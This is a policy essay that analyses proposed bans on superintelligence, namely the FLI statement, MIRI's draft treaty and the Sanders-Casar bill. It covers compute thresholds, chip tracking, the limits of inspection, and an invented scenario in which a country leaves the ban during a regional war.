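In *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI*, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller says he thinks a taboo is possible, because generations of films and novels have already taught people to fear artificial minds and campaigners do not have to create a stigma from scratch. One commenter objected that AI is too profitable and too loosely defined to stigmatise, and that human cloning is the only close precedent. Another called the promised gains from human-level AI speculative and said the case for narrower AI was much stronger.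 If campaigners can get the public to separate the two, people could accept a taboo on superintelligence without giving up the tools they use.

The coalition for a ban is broad. According to *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. But their statement opposes superintelligence only until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". A conditional ban, unlike the Ottawa Convention's total ban, invites every government to argue that its own project has met the condition.

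James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted by Roussel and colleagues, expects competition to defeat a ban on frontier AI and warns that an American halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China". His argument is strong against a unilateral ban but weaker against the joint ban that Roussel and colleagues defend. A joint ban could still fail if each side suspects the other of cheating, and stigma does little to ease that suspicion.

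In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) prefer deterrence. They expect states to disable any rival project that threatens to produce superintelligence, by sabotage if necessary, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Such attacks would supply the retaliation that was missing on Russia's border, and would come before the weapon existed. Deterrence would depend on governments expecting an attack if they tried to build superintelligence, whether or not they thought it shameful.

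However, deterrence gives each state a reason to hide its most advanced work. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also consider deterrence a promising alternative to racing, but they doubt that it could halt AI progress permanently and warn that it could escalate. If companies made their data centres very hard to hack or sabotage, a government that wanted to stop a rival would have to threaten missile strikes.

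## Would a ban on frontier AI survive a regional war?

A ban on frontier AI probably would not survive a regional war if it rested on stigma alone. A government that kept its chips and engineers could train a stronger model within a few months, before a six-month notice period ran out. Inspections and chip controls would give its rivals more warning and could clear up false suspicions, but a frightened government could still expel the inspectors.

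### What the proposals would forbid

No government has adopted such a ban. The proposals range from a single sentence to a full draft treaty.

The Future of Life Institute released the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025 and collected almost 65,000 signatures, including those of eight Nobel laureates. The one-sentence statement, which Hardin prints in full, calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific agreement that development can proceed safely and "strong public buy-in". It has no terms on membership, inspection, exit or penalties. If governments endorsed it without adding such terms, the ban would rest entirely on stigma.

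The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The MIRI draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether a model had that ability, so the draft limits the number of calculations used to train it. Training runs above 10²⁴ operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) are prohibited, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The draft treats any unauthorised run above these limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

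This limit is strict. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times as many operations to train V3, a model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. The MIRI researchers set the limit low because better methods keep making each operation more productive.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would bind only people and companies under American law. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its staff and rules in place (Stan 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

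The bill's widest rule would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "precursor" trait, such as the ability to automate AI research. Del Schlangen objects in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that the sponsors say current models can already automate such research, so the bill would outlaw AI that companies now use. This is a serious problem for a ban that needs public support, because people would struggle to see their everyday tools as shameful. Casar has since said that a narrower bill, against AI that builds better AI, is a priority.

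| | Statement on Superintelligence | MIRI draft | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids | Developing superintelligence until its two conditions are met | Large training runs, and research that leads towards superintelligence | Superintelligence and "precursor" systems; for now, other advanced development too |
| Who must join | Nobody | The United States and China first, then as many states as possible | Nobody outside the United States |
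| Checking | None | Chip registers, inspectors and intelligence services | A federal department that reviews models |
| Leaving | No procedure | A state outside loses access to AI chips | Congress could repeal the law |
| Violators | No penalty | Sanctions, loss of hardware, and action to stop the project | Up to 20 years in prison; a "corporate death penalty" for companies |

According to Cappelletti (2026), Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence has little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress, although some employees of leading AI companies support it.

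Diplomacy has produced much less than any of these texts proposes. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Trump said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The "joint guardrails" that he and Xi Jinping discussed in November still have no published details. Under the MIRI draft, the US and Chinese governments would run the ban together and inspect each other's data centres.

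### What inspectors could see

Verification would start with hardware, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips that few companies can make. According to the MIRI draft, Nvidia designs most AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the advanced processors inside them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print those processors. Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to the data centre.

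Governments would also have to find the chips that already exist. Each government would have 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it into a declared building. The government would then update its register every 90 days. Other governments could check the entries against satellite images, electricity use and sales records.

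Small clusters are much harder to find than large ones. The table combines the researchers' judgments about detection with their assumption that a cluster trains at half its theoretical speed. The longer run uses 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the draft's limit.

| Cluster size, in H100 chips | Could others find it? | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easily | 3 hours | 12 days |
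| 10,000 | Probably | 1 day | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | With difficulty | 4 months | 32 years |
| 16 | No need to register it | 2 years | 200 years |

A thousand chips would have cost roughly $31 million in 2025, which many governments could afford. With that many chips, a government could break the limit unnoticed in 12 days, but the longer run would take about three years. Chip tracking would therefore probably catch a government racing towards much stronger models but miss small violations.

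Inspectors would also need to know what the registered chips are doing. They could watch power use, heat and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. Training sends far more data between chips than running a finished model does, at least with 2025 methods. Slow cables between the chips could therefore limit a data centre to running existing models.

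Chips with tamper-resistant controls might eventually replace many of the inspectors. The MIRI researchers rely on a 2024 estimate by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers that controls strong enough to withstand a capable government would take two to five years to develop. Less secure versions could be ready within months. The researchers knew of no significant progress in the year after the estimate, so a ban that began soon would depend on on-site inspectors.

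### What they would miss

Better training methods leave no trace that a satellite could detect. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. If that continued for two years, training that once needed 10,000 chips would need about 1,100, roughly the number at which detection becomes doubtful. The MIRI draft therefore bans some research as well as large training runs, and proposes interviews with researchers and asylum for whistleblowers.

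The researchers estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, a few hundred of them critical. The Soviet biological weapons programme was far larger, yet Western governments needed a defector to get a clear account of it. Offering asylum to defectors may work better than trying to monitor every scientist.

Copied models are an even harder problem, because a finished model is a file that someone can duplicate and hide. By mid-2025 companies had trained 50 to 100 models above the proposed limit and had published many of them for anyone to download. The draft would not stop people from using these models. It would only cap further training at 10²³ operations, to prevent large-scale retraining.

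A government could also split 1,000 chips among 63 sites, each with few enough to avoid registration, and train one model across all of them over ordinary connections. Training this way is slow and technically awkward today. The draft would ban research into improving the method, but that ban would be as hard to check as any other ban on research.

The MIRI researchers thought in 2025 that existing models did not obviously help much in building stronger ones, so inspectors could focus on new training. That assumption is already out of date. Reason cites a METR estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI used in research. Inspectors would now also need to know what people were asking existing models, which is far more intrusive than counting chips.

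Under the draft, a government that suspected a hidden site could ask for a challenge inspection. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving in the meantime. But every member of the ruling council would have to consent, and the first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. Russia similarly used a veto to protect Syria from chemical weapons investigators. Each government could still use its own satellites and spies, but they would be least reliable for small sites.

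### An invented crisis

The countries and most of the numbers in this scenario are invented. Countries A and B have joined a ban on large training runs. A regional war breaks out between an ally of A and an ally of B, and A suspects that B has resumed training. Any member can leave with six months' notice, as under the Ottawa Convention.

Each country has a data centre with 100,000 chips, which could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 12 days. Reassembling a team and its data takes two months. In the version with chip controls, slow cables connect the chips. Replacing the cables takes another two months, and nobody can start while inspectors are there.

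| Month | Ban resting on stigma alone | Ban with chip controls and inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | War begins, and A sees power use rising at B's data centre | The same |
| 2 | B says it is serving ordinary users. A cannot check, and secretly starts preparing | Inspectors confirm that the site is running existing models. A still fears a hidden site and starts preparing |
| 3 | A gives notice, and B starts preparing too | A gives notice, and B starts preparing too |
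| 4 | A trains a new model in secret | Inspectors stay, and nobody trains |
| 5 | B does the same | The same |
| 6–8 | Both use models that the ban forbids | Inspectors stay, and A can still take back its notice |
| 9 | A's exit becomes lawful | A's exit takes effect, inspectors leave and engineers start replacing cables |
| 11 | | A trains a new model |

If stigma alone enforces the ban, A has its new model about six weeks after giving notice, four and a half months before it can lawfully leave. B may not have broken the ban before A did. A acted because it could not tell ordinary use from training, and its breach then gave B a good reason to follow.

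The result depends mostly on the assumption that A needs two months to prepare. If preparation took more than about six and a half months, A's new model would not be ready before its exit became lawful. But two months seems plausible for a country whose companies still run large models every day, because most of the staff, buildings and software would still be in place.

With inspections, A needs more than eight months from giving notice, and B knows about it throughout. That gives the allies time to end the war and A time to change its mind, as Eritrea did over the mine ban. Inspectors also settle the original suspicion about B's data centre within weeks. They cannot rule out a hidden site, but a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would complete less than a sixth of the long run in six months.

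However, this delay assumes that A obeys the exit rules. If A expelled the inspectors in month 3, it could replace the cables and have its model in month 5, only a month later than with no controls. B would know at once and could threaten to follow or try to disable the data centre. So inspections mostly give warning, which is useful only if other governments are prepared to act on it.

A physical limit could outlast a country's withdrawal from the ban. The MIRI draft estimates that if governments dismantled the existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. A six-month notice period would then hardly matter.

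### Terms that could make a ban last

The Ottawa Convention's rule against leaving during a war would not have bound A or B, since only their allies were fighting. A broader rule could cover states that support one side, but governments would argue about what counts as support, and the rule could push nervous governments to leave early, as the original did. A more useful rule would keep inspectors in place until a withdrawal takes effect, and would forbid preparing for training as well as training itself. A government could still break this rule, but others would notice.

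Physical removal has a better record. Finland destroyed its mines and now has to wait far longer for new ones than the notice period lasts. Ukraine, by contrast, had destroyed only part of its Soviet stocks when it entered the war.

The MIRI draft takes a middle course by keeping the chips under monitoring. This lets people keep using existing AI, which a billion users would probably insist on, but it leaves a member much closer to rearming than Finland was. The draft does let the council limit yearly chip production so that members cannot stockpile chips before leaving, which seems a sensible precaution.

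Which countries join may matter more than either of these. If a ban included both the United States and China, each would have a reason not to leave, since a country that left could expect the other to resume training. In the exit model, the threat of such a response was the strongest protection, and the mine ban lacked it because Russia never joined.

The Sanders-Casar bill lacks this protection. It would direct the government to seek agreements abroad, but Americans would have to stop before anyone else agreed to. MIRI's researchers estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, opposes the bill partly for this reason. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he accepts that a temporary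 pause of some years might be necessary but calls a permanent, unilateral ban excessive. Casar answers, as Roll Call reports, that no other industry can rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a fair argument for regulating American companies, but it doesn't explain how the ban would survive if China continued.

Exposed states might stay in a ban longer if stronger ones promised to defend them. But NATO's promise of collective defence did not keep the five states in the mine ban treaty, and Ukraine's 1994 security assurances did not protect it. To work, a guarantee would presumably have to make an attack seem so unlikely that a government stopped looking for other ways to defend itself.

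Taiwan would be the hardest case, because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it. The MIRI researchers suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without formally joining, as it does for its nuclear sites under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. But a war over Taiwan could set the ban's two leading members against each other and stop inspections at the factories where chip tracking begins. The mine ban has neither problem, because it never depended on Russia's cooperation or on a single place.

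Penalties for leaving a frontier AI ban could be much stronger than the criticism that Lithuania and Finland faced. Under the MIRI draft, states outside the agreement could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them, and members would own the only legal supply. This threat would be powerful against most countries but weak against the United States, whose companies design the chips, and it would weaken against China as its own chip industry grows.

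### The case against strict terms

Strict terms might keep out the countries that matter most. The mine ban's supporters could reasonably choose a stricter treaty over American membership, since every country that destroyed its mines made some ground safer. A ban on superintelligence without the United States or China would leave a leading developer free to continue, so its supporters could not reasonably make the same choice.

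Both governments would have serious reasons to refuse. Under the MIRI draft, foreign inspectors could see the code and data behind medium-sized training runs, and the researchers admit that verification might leak sensitive information. Armies would not want rivals inside their data centres. The draft offers lighter inspections for sensitive sites, but a government would be most likely to hide a forbidden project in a military data centre, so those sites would need the strictest inspections.

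Enforcement could also spread a war. The MIRI draft argues that states may need to take "pre-emptive actions" in self-defence against a superintelligence project. In the invented crisis, A might have attacked B's data centre in month 2 over power use that turned out to be innocent. The draft tries to prevent this with short deadlines. An accused government must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, compared with 28 days under the Ottawa Convention. Even so, a government that expected an attack would have another reason to hide its most important work.

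Governments could also misuse the ban at home, since tracking researchers and concentrating AI in a few supervised buildings would suit an authoritarian state. The MIRI researchers answer that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power even more, perhaps in the hands of one to ten people. This is plausible if superintelligence is close, but the surveillance would begin immediately, and the danger it is meant to prevent is uncertain.

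Some researchers who worry about superintelligence have therefore proposed a delay instead of a ban. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 and thinks people can slow it but not prevent it. Governments might find a delay with an end date easier to accept, but the agreement could become less stable as that date approached, because each side would want to be ready to resume training on the first permitted day.

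The MIRI researchers would rather reach the full agreement in stages. Countries could first exchange information, then register only data centres with more than 100,000 chips, and add smaller ones as inspectors gained experience. The 1963 test ban treaty started this way, leaving out underground nuclear tests, which other countries could not reliably detect. A gradual start would be easier to accept, but the researchers acknowledge that it would also give governments more time to hide chips before the rules covered smaller sites.
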